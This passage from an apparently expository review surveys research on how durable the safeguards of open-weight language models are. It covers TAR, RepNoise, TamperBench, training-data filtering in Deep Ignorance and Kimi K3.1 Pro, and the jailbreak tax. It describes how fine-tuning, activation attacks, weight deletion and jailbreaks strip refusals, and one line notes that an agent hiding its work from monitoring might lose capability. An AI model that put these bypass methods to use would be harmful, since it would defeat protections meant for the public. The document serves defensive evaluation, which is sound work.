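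2. Simulated attackers fine-tune copies of the model.
3. The developer measures *S* on the attacked copies and *K* on the original.
4. The developer adjusts the original weights to lower both, and returns to step 2. In the main experiments, this happened 750 times.

Step 4 uses a shortcut because calculating exactly how a small change to the original would affect the result of a 64-step attack takes a great deal of computation. TAR treats the attack's total change to the weights as fixed and applies the correction for the attacked copy directly to the original.

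The choice of *S* made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about hazardous text, which eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step. When they instead tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the model learned to make that error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered.

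"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, against up to 26 attacks, most of which use 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where guessing scores 25%, and on a test of general knowledge that leaves out subjects related to the Proxy.

| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, no defense | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, no defense | General knowledge, with TAR |
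|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

An older method of suppressing knowledge started almost as low as TAR in biology, at 31.2%, but averaged 64.9% after the attacks. TAR's advantage was large, though it lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

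### Small changes that broke the defenses

One version of the TAR paper claims that the method withstands hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and another claims up to 5,000 steps and a total of 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the second claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They also tested RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward random noise. Its developers had reported that a model with this defense still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

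Qi and colleagues mostly kept to attacks that the defenses were supposed to resist. They first repeated the original tests, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data. The original code had kept that order fixed, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues ran three of the published TAR attacks five times each with the data shuffled. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the score of the undefended model. RepNoise also failed in some of the repeated runs.

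Replacing the researchers' own training program with a widely used one, an equally minor change, made the attacks on both defenses more reliable. So did a small adjustment to the settings of an attack on TAR. The TAR paper had reported that a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning largely broke the defense, but did not emphasize this in its claims.

One of the released TAR models still had much of its knowledge even before anyone fine-tuned it. The standard test is based only on which of four letters the model rates as most likely, and by that measure the model scored no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right. A second release fixed this but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

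To find out whether the defenses had removed knowledge or only hidden it, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on material that did not contain it. Such training should not restore knowledge that a model has lost. But the TAR model recovered most of its accuracy on the biology questions after training on data that its developers had chosen as safe to keep. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its harmful behavior.

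Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason for TAR's partial success. In some attacks, the error rose sharply in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid a similar weakness when they chose *S*. An attack that avoided the early damage consistently recovered most of the knowledge.

The original paper reported averages, which made these weaknesses harder to see. Of the 28 biology attacks, 20 used the same fine-tuning approach and the same data with different settings. Suppose, hypothetically, that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy and two raise it to 65%. The average is about 28%, which looks like near-total success for the defense, but an attacker needs only one of the two attacks that worked.

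A defense that fails against a deliberate attacker may still stop a company from removing safeguards by accident, and it may make removal harder for some attackers. Qi and colleagues do not conclude that the research is worthless, but they object to claims that are broader than the tests behind them. They compare durability with the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover longer attempts or different tools.

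### How to measure durability

A comparable rating for a model has to state the attacker's budget. Papers usually report the number of fine-tuning steps, but a step can process a few examples or many, so a fair comparison also needs the amount of data. Computing time is more useful for judging who could afford an attack. The cost of finding or writing suitable training data may matter even more, and step counts don't include it.

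The rating also has to cover a variety of attacks, because a defense that resists one may not have been tested against the others. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider every change that someone with the model's files could make, including fine-tuning the model, deleting some of its weights, storing them less precisely, merging the model with another one, and training a new model on its answers. They write that current safeguards typically fail across this range.

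For each kind of attack, evaluators need to search over settings, repeat the runs and use the best result as the security score, because that is the one a real attacker will keep. The average is useful as a rough guide to how long an attacker might have to search.

Finally, evaluators have to check that the model still works before the attack, since a defense that ruins the model leaves nothing of value to protect. They also have to check it afterward, because an attacker has little use for a model that the attack has ruined.

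### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, applied these principles to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses, including TAR. They tested each model against nine kinds of tampering: two forms of harmless fine-tuning, six forms of malicious fine-tuning, and one attack on the model's activations. For each pairing of model and tampering, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials.

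From each search, the researchers kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 (a refusal) to 1. The result they kept averaged above 0.74 for every model. Because no answer can score above 1, each altered model must have answered at least 74% of the harmful requests.

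For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. Building a jailbreak technique into the fine-tuning usually did the most damage, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as effective, so an attacker would not need an unusual method. Even fine-tuning on harmless examples made the models more harmful, with little loss of ability.

TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the most of the five defended models. But it scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of this loss came from wrong answers, and part came from not giving answers in the requested format. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TAR because the main TamperBench score measures whether models comply with harmful requests, while TAR was mainly meant to suppress specialist knowledge.

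Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Four of the seven changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models.

The defenses did better against a weaker attack that trained the model briefly on mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned its settings for this attack, a defense called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster did little against full-strength fine-tuning, where every version, tuned or untuned, scored at least 0.82. This supports Qi and colleagues' suggestion that current defenses might prevent some accidents but do not stop a capable attacker.

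Larger models were no safer in a small follow-up. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B to 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, in searches that were shorter and covered one or two kinds of attack.

TAR's history fits a wider pattern that Casper and colleagues found in their review. Papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when outside researchers test the defenses, the best ones hold for only several hundred. Much of the gap probably arises because developers test whether a defense works against the attacks they had in mind, while outsiders look for an attack that gets through. A developer's durability figure is therefore best read as a result for the attacks it tried, not as the minimum effort any attacker would need.

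### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning can quickly restore suppressed knowledge because most of it is still in the weights. If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to find material on it and train the model on that material. This is the idea behind *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats.

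The researchers designed a two-stage filter. For the first stage, an AI model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be used for harm, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small AI classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labeled documents, checked the rest and rejected those it scored as too likely to be hazardous. The first stage is fast because it only looks up words, and the second keeps harmless documents that happen to use the same words.

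The strong filter skipped the classifier and rejected every document that contained two or more of the terms. It removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of those in a final phase of training, which contained more specialist material. The weak filter treated the pre-training data the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

Always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. To better measure what the models knew, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which a model rates each answer separately and never sees the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, reading and common sense did not noticeably fall.

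### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defenses added after training. They also passed the kind of test that TAR had failed, because fine-tuning on unrelated text did not improve their knowledge of biological threats. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material.

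Still, the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. At the same training speed, several hundred steps would take less than an hour. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more.

The researchers expect data to be the greater obstacle. The attack used an existing collection of biology documents, and creating that collection and its related tests had cost more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble, because the attacker would need the expertise to recognize it. But nobody has measured how the effort put into the data affects the attack's success, so this part of the case is still a hypothesis.

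The evidence is also thinner than TamperBench's in one respect. The main fine-tuning result is an average of four runs, with no broad search for the most damaging settings. O'Brien and colleagues say that better attacks could probably get more out of their models. TamperBench's experiments do not settle this, because they tested whether models refuse and did not include models with filtered training data.

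A model's ignorance also gives little protection when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and asked them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. This may matter little for a single fact, since a person who can find the passage could read it without the model's help. It matters more for a long task in which the model has to combine many documents and apply them.

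Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied passage, so combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than filtering alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping this would make the truth harder to learn. They found no convincing benefit over filtering, and the false documents often raised scores on the test.

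### Filtering in gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The evidence from OpenAI's gpt-oss models is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous documents out of their training data, but Casper and colleagues report that the filtering was ineffective. They suspect that success depends on the details of the filter. This is hard to check because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it used for filtering. OpenAI's fine-tuned version could also use a web browser in the biology tests, so it could have looked things up even if the filter had been perfect.

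The second case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training and says the weights will be published by November 4. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company noticed during this training that the model was steadily getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the subsequent reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release but kept general coding tasks.

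Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. In its in-house test, a model receives the source code and compiled version of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the program's defenses on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

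| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points. Without it, the new training would have raised the score to about 57 points above Kimi K3's, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain. The true effect may be even smaller. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro solved 19 and 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

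Maier reports that Moonshot wanted to keep its open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, a more modest aim than making the model harmless. The company says that closed models released at least three months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro, and that open models also benefit defenders, such as teams that check old code. By Moonshot's figures, the removal put the model below DeepSeek's instead of above it. But the comparison depends on a private test that may be fairly easy. Kimi K3 solved a third of its tasks, yet did not achieve arbitrary code execution with any of 41 flaws in the British and American government tests in July.

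Neither Maier nor Constantin describes any test of whether the reduction would survive fine-tuning, which is the main question for an open-weight release. There is reason to doubt that it would, because Moonshot removed data only from later stages, and what Kimi K3 had already learned about security probably remained. In Moonshot's comparison, the same starting model reached 90.5% when the security material was included. An attacker would need to obtain similar material and pay for the training, and Moonshot has not estimated what that would cost. For a model with nearly 3 trillion weights, the computing alone would be far more expensive than in *Deep Ignorance*.

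### Making missing knowledge harder to learn

Several newer methods are meant to improve on removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, which could keep more of the useful text, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. The paper also cites evidence that removing unwanted content on a subject from pre-training data can make it harder to teach a model to refuse requests on that subject correctly. A developer who uses both filtering and refusal training therefore has to test them together.

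*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate unwanted knowledge in a chosen part of the weights during training and then delete that part. One training run produces two models, so a developer could give the full version to trusted users and publish the version with the part deleted. The experiments used harmless stand-ins, such as knowledge of Spanish, and models too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. The researchers expect that the model could still use the missing information if a user supplied it, which is also a weakness of data filtering.

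Filtering may also work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger language models, up to 1.8 billion weights. The paper itself covers models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, and measures durability as the computing power needed to recover a lost ability by fine-tuning. A developer can compare that amount directly with the computing power needed to train a new model, beyond which further protection serves little purpose.

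The largest reported improvement over filtering alone comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). Its method filters the data and also, at intervals during pre-training, adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. The tests used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to make it predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, but this trade-off improved as models got larger. The method would suit frontier models well if that trend continued up to their size, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 3,000 times as large as the 1-billion-weight model.

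## Whether a result on one test predicts the others

Evaluators can run a refusal test for less than a dollar. Finding a new jailbreak can take an expert most of a working day, and a fine-tuning study like OpenAI's needs a large computing budget. If a good score on the refusal test reliably predicted good scores on the other tests, evaluators could skip them. It would also matter less which test evaluators relied on most, because the results would usually be similar.

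### Refusals and jailbreaks

A model can refuse almost every direct harmful request and still have very little resistance to attack. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) at FAR.AI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

Most models lose less than that, but some loss is normal. When MLCommons tested 39 models for an earlier version of its jailbreak benchmark, every one scored worse under attack than on its ordinary safety rating. In the newer benchmark, the three smallest models gave many more unsafe answers under attack and three larger ones gave fewer, so a ranking based on refusals of plain requests may not hold under attack. Maple and colleagues call ordinary safety and jailbreak robustness "related but separate". Two models with similar scores on plain requests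 can differ greatly in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards.

They also describe how a model could do better under attack than on plain requests. A developer may train it to reject any request that shows signs of a jailbreak, even a harmless one. The model would then do well against known techniques, but the training might not help against new ones, and the model might still answer some undisguised harmful requests.

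Refusal scores also vary too little to predict much. If two models both answer about 1% of plain harmful requests, an evaluator can't tell from those scores that an expert could jailbreak one of them in ten minutes but would need seven hours for the other.

Even two jailbreak tests can give different results for the same model. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares attacks that use a single message with attacks that continue over a conversation. The difference in success rate ranged from −35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it has a reason to stress weaknesses, but differences in both directions do not simply make models look worse. A benchmark limited to single messages, such as MLCommons's, could therefore rank models quite differently from a red team that holds conversations with them.

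### Fine-tuning and attacks that need no training

Developers who harden a model against fine-tuning might hope to protect it against easier attacks as well. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests this on three open-weight models:

- Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built in safety during pre-training
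- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, which makes the model's general abilities deteriorate if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data

Two kinds of attack, neither involving training, substantially raised the models' share of harmful responses and showed that safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning were brittle. One used the text and instructions that the model receives, and the other interfered with the internal activations involved in refusing. Anyone who runs a private copy of a model can use either attack, and both cost much less than fine-tuning.

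The self-destructive safeguard takes effect during fine-tuning, so an attack that includes no fine-tuning never sets it off. The study recommends that developers test a model against all three kinds of tampering (with prompts, activations and weights) before they release it.

A companion study, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, reports that similar attacks raised success rates against hardened models from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The range is wide partly because the defenses differ. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that TAR kept part of its protection, while a self-destructive defense did little better than no defense. Resistance to fine-tuning can therefore be some evidence of resistance to simpler attacks, but an evaluator has to check each defense.

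Good results on refusal tests also don't show that a model's safeguards will survive fine-tuning. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) points out that a company that completely solved jailbreaks would still be exposed through its fine-tuning service. Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open-weight models and made all of them harmful, so refusal scores could not have identified any that would resist.

### Predicting jailbreaks that nobody has tried

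Tampering tests may still help predict how well a model will resist new jailbreaks. A company that keeps its weights private mainly worries about jailbreaks, and it can't directly test the ones that nobody has invented yet. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, propose tampering as a substitute. They compare it to designing a building for several times the load it will carry, and reason that a model that withstands changes to its weights and activations should also withstand whatever an attacker can type.

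The researchers tested this mainly on models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology, and saved eight versions during each training run. Adding a public TAR model brought the total to 65.

The researchers attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input, and the other six tampered with the model: two altered its activations, one deleted some of its weights, one fine-tuned it on harmless text and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. The researchers measured how much each attack raised accuracy on the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where guessing scores 25%. Each attack had to work on any question, so that it could not succeed just by pushing the model toward one answer.

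The table shows the most successful version of each of several defenses. The last column gives a rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the model answers ordinary open-ended questions.

| Defense | Accuracy before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
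| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning, which disrupts activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of Language Memory, which trains the model to imitate ignorance | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering raised the circuit-breaking model's accuracy by 40 points. Most of that gain must have come from knowledge the model still had, since the same tampering raised the undefended model's accuracy by only one point. An evaluator who tried only the input attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

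The defenses also rank differently under the two kinds of attack. Input attacks recovered more from the model with Random Misdirection than from the one with circuit breaking, but tampering recovered less from it. The model with TAR resisted both, but it answered ordinary questions so poorly that its resistance means little.

### A cautious estimate and a prediction

For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of the two fine-tuning attacks that used biology papers against the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then repeated the comparison with a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

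A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate jailbreak risk, though the estimate will usually be too high and may be far too high. For the circuit-breaking model, the estimated gain would have been up to 40 points, while the best of the five input attacks achieved two. The overestimate doesn't matter for an open-weight release, because attackers can fine-tune the model too. But a company that restricted a hosted service because of such an estimate might give up useful features to prevent attacks that nobody could carry out.

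Milder kinds of tampering better predicted which models jailbreaks would affect most. Models that were more vulnerable to activation attacks, weight deletion or fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to be more vulnerable to the five input attacks. The relationships were weaker for the institute's private attack, and only weight deletion and fine-tuning on harmless text still clearly helped to predict its success. Fine-tuning on biology papers probably predicts less well because it recovered so much from nearly every model that little difference remained between models to relate to other results.

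The researchers also measured how much tampering results add to what an evaluator knows from input attacks. They used the results of a few attacks to predict the success of the worst input attack on each model, and checked the predictions on models from an unlearning method they had left out of the calculation. With four attacks to predict from, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using input attacks alone and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation explained, which rises from about 59% to 69%.

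This improvement is modest and applies only to the worst case. Tampering results did not consistently help to predict how well input attacks worked on average. Results from input attacks already predict one another well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so tampering results could add little. An attack unlike any of the five might be harder to predict from them, and tampering tests might then help more.

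All 11 attacks seem to have something in common. In a principal component analysis, which combines correlated measurements into a smaller number of underlying dimensions, three dimensions accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success. Three would have accounted for only 27% if the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable. But the researchers did not put the attacks on a common scale, so those with the largest effects influence the result most, and the 89% does not mean that one attack can substitute for another.

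### Limits of the prediction

All 65 models come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and another family might behave differently. The models are also far from independent, because most are snapshots of the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues therefore treat their significance figures as a rough guide rather than as formal tests.

The main experiments are also about suppressed knowledge, whereas most jailbreaks target refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight trained or intended to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on all except the compliant one. There was no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the input attacks, but nine models may be too few to detect one.

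They also tried a private attack from Haize Labs, an AI testing company, that works over several turns of conversation. The success rates of tampering attacks correlated well with those of this attack but generally did not exceed them. Fine-tuning therefore gives a less dependable cautious estimate of an attack's success when the attacker can hold a conversation, as any real attacker can.

Finally, the predictions transferred poorly to a different test of the same subject. Models that scored well on the Proxy also tended to score well on the UK institute's own evaluation of dangerous biology skills (a correlation of 0.64). After the researchers corrected for this correlation, results from most kinds of tampering did little to predict how models would score on the institute's evaluation. A developer worried about models giving practical help in a laboratory can't assume that a tampering result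 on multiple-choice questions applies.

### Why results might carry over

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. An answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, but the training does little to stop a harmful answer that has already begun. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes this as a weakness that most current safety methods share and that nearly all recent jailbreaks exploit.

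*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) connects the same weakness to fine-tuning. It proposes fine-tuning that limits changes to the opening of the answer, which should make safeguards harder to get around. If shallow refusals cause both problems, a model that is easy to jailbreak should also lose its refusals easily when fine-tuned, and deeper safety training should improve both results.

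Some evidence from inside models suggests a common mechanism. In small experiments with Llama-2 models, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) finds a correlation of about 0.96 between jailbreak success and an internal signal connected with refusal as the model takes on different personas. The experiments covered only five personas and one kind of attack.

A shared cause would mostly help evaluators predict failures. If a model's refusals are shallow, evaluators have reason to expect it to be vulnerable to both jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Deep refusals remove only that weakness, and the model may have others.

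### Why results might not carry over

Different methods of removing safeguards can change different things inside a model. Safety training creates a measurable separation between a model's activations on harmful and harmless content. According to *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), some ways of altering a model collapse or rotate this separation and others leave it intact. A model may therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after it has stopped refusing. A safeguard that protects this distinction would not stop an attack that changes only how the model acts on it.

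Another reason is that a service with an excellent external filter may resist months of red-teaming even if the model behind it refuses poorly. That result applies only while the filter is in place. For instance, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lead FAR.AI's leaderboard, but this is no evidence of what someone who stole their weights could do.

A model trained on carefully filtered data may lack dangerous knowledge, so it might comply with every request about a biological weapon but get all the important details wrong. It would fail a refusal test that only records whether the model refused or complied, and a jailbreak test scored the same way would have no refusals to bypass. Yet the model could show little dangerous capability when tested after fine-tuning. Hardened models are often in the reverse position. Kuo and colleagues point out that safeguards that leave harmful knowledge in the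 model remain open to simpler attacks than fine-tuning.

### What an evaluator can infer

Some inferences follow from what each person can do. Someone who is free to write any input can choose to write a plain request. Someone who holds the weights can leave them unchanged and use any input. For a fixed set of harmful requests and one standard of harm, let *a* be the share that the model alone answers harmfully when a person just asks, *b* the share when an attacker uses the best possible inputs, and *c* the share when the attacker can also change the model. Then:

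*a* ≤ *b* ≤ *c*

If *a* is above the developer's limit, *b* and *c* are too, and if *c* is below the limit, so are *a* and *b*. But *b* and *c* can be high even when *a* is low, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals were a poor guide to them.

These letters stand for true worst cases, and a test can find only part of them. A failure is therefore usually stronger evidence than a pass, provided the graders judged the answers correctly.

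A fine-tuning test on its own does not measure *c* either. Suppose a developer will accept harmful answers to at most 5 of 100 requests. The model answers 1 when asked plainly and 40 under the best known jailbreak. After a fine-tuning attack, it answers only 3 when asked plainly, because its safeguard was hardened. That last result is within the developer's limit, but anyone who downloads the model can use the jailbreak, so *c* is at least 40%. The ICML studies found this kind of gap in hardened models. For an open-weight release, evaluators should therefore combine tampering with jailbreaks and judge the model by the most harmful result from any test.

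Tests have to use the same standard of harm for their results to be comparable. If one test measures whether a model is willing to help with a harmful request and another measures whether its help is useful, a model can fail the first and pass the second without contradiction.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain harmful requests** | People who simply ask this version will seldom get harmful answers. It does not limit what an attacker can get. | Jailbreakers and people with the weights can get the same answers, because they can ask too. |
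| **Jailbreaks against a hosted service** | The service resists attacks of the kind and effort tried. The weights alone may not. | No layer stopped the attack, and removing the filters would not make the model safer. |
| **Jailbreaks against the model alone** | The model resists those inputs without help from filters. Fine-tuning may still remove its refusals. | A downloaded copy is open to the attack. A service may still block it with a filter. |
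| **Refusals after fine-tuning** | The safeguard survived that training. Jailbreaks and other kinds of tampering need their own tests. | Refusals give little protection once the weights are public. A hosted service may still be hard to jailbreak. |
| **Dangerous capability after removal and further training** | The model probably can't give much help with that harm, whether or not it refuses, unless an attacker trains it better than the evaluators did. | The ability is within an attacker's reach if they have the weights. Whether users of a service can get at it depends on the safeguards. |

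The table leaves out over-refusal and usefulness for ordinary work, which evaluators have to test separately.

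## Whether a model stays capable once its safeguards are bypassed

Bypassing a model's safeguards can make it less capable. A jailbreak can garble the question or disrupt the model's reasoning, and fine-tuning or editing the weights can damage its knowledge. An attacker gains little from a harmful answer that is wrong, but a compliance test would still count a confident, unworkable laboratory procedure as a successful attack. Evaluators therefore need to measure how much ability the model keeps after its safeguards are bypassed.

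Most of the evidence suggests that bypassing a model's safeguards doesn't reduce its capabilities enough, or reliably enough, for developers to count on the loss as an extra layer of protection.

### The jailbreak tax

It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon would work, and hard to tell how good they would have been without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used biology questions and mathematics problems, and got models to refuse them in three ways:

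- They gave the model a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject.
- They fine-tuned the model to refuse such questions.
- They rewrote mathematics problems to mention bombs or other dangerous subjects, which triggered the model's existing safeguards. To make sure that odd wording was not the cause of any errors, they kept a problem only if the model could solve a matching version about unicorns or similar harmless things.

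The researchers then applied eight kinds of attack and checked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without refusals

The jailbroken model's accuracy is calculated only from the questions it answered, so an attack that rarely works can still have a jailbreak tax of zero.

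The tax, meaning the share of its accuracy that a model loses under attack, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems, and the most damaging attack on that set removed 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% on the rewritten problems. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so an evaluator can't estimate one from the other. Simply telling the model to disregard the standing instruction to refuse didn't reduce the model's accuracy, which shows that the losses came from the attacks and not from the refusals themselves.

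The percentages depend partly on the type of test. Llama 3.1 70B got 79.2% of the four-option biology questions right. If it had lost all its knowledge and guessed, it would still have scored about 25%, a tax of 68%. Guessing would score close to zero on mathematics problems without answer options, so a 68% tax there would mean the model could still solve some of them.

### Smaller losses in newer models

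Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and found that jailbreaks reduced the larger models' accuracy about as much as the smallest one's. A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that among Anthropic's Claude models, the more capable ones lost less. The study tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

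| Test | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Opus 4.6 with long reasoning: normal → jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (biology) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Virology questions | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Multi-step DNA cloning problems | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

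Nearly two thirds of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from the cloning problems. On the other four tests, it lost between 0% and about 6%.

The two studies used different attacks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Many of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks disguise the text of the request, and a stronger model is better at working out what the text means. The largest losses in capability in the earlier study came from attacks in which a second AI model rewrites the request. If the rewriting drops a number or a condition, the attacked model can't restore it, however strong it is. None of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks needs a second model.

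Zhu and colleagues also found that an automated attack that was very effective against Anthropic's filters lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. So a developer can't assume that an attack that gets past good filters will also make the model's answers much less accurate.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's capability more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question sets. The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. A jailbreak designed for agents might lower the score less. But the agent did much of its work in plain text, which a provider's monitoring could have caught, and hiding all of it might have reduced its capability further.

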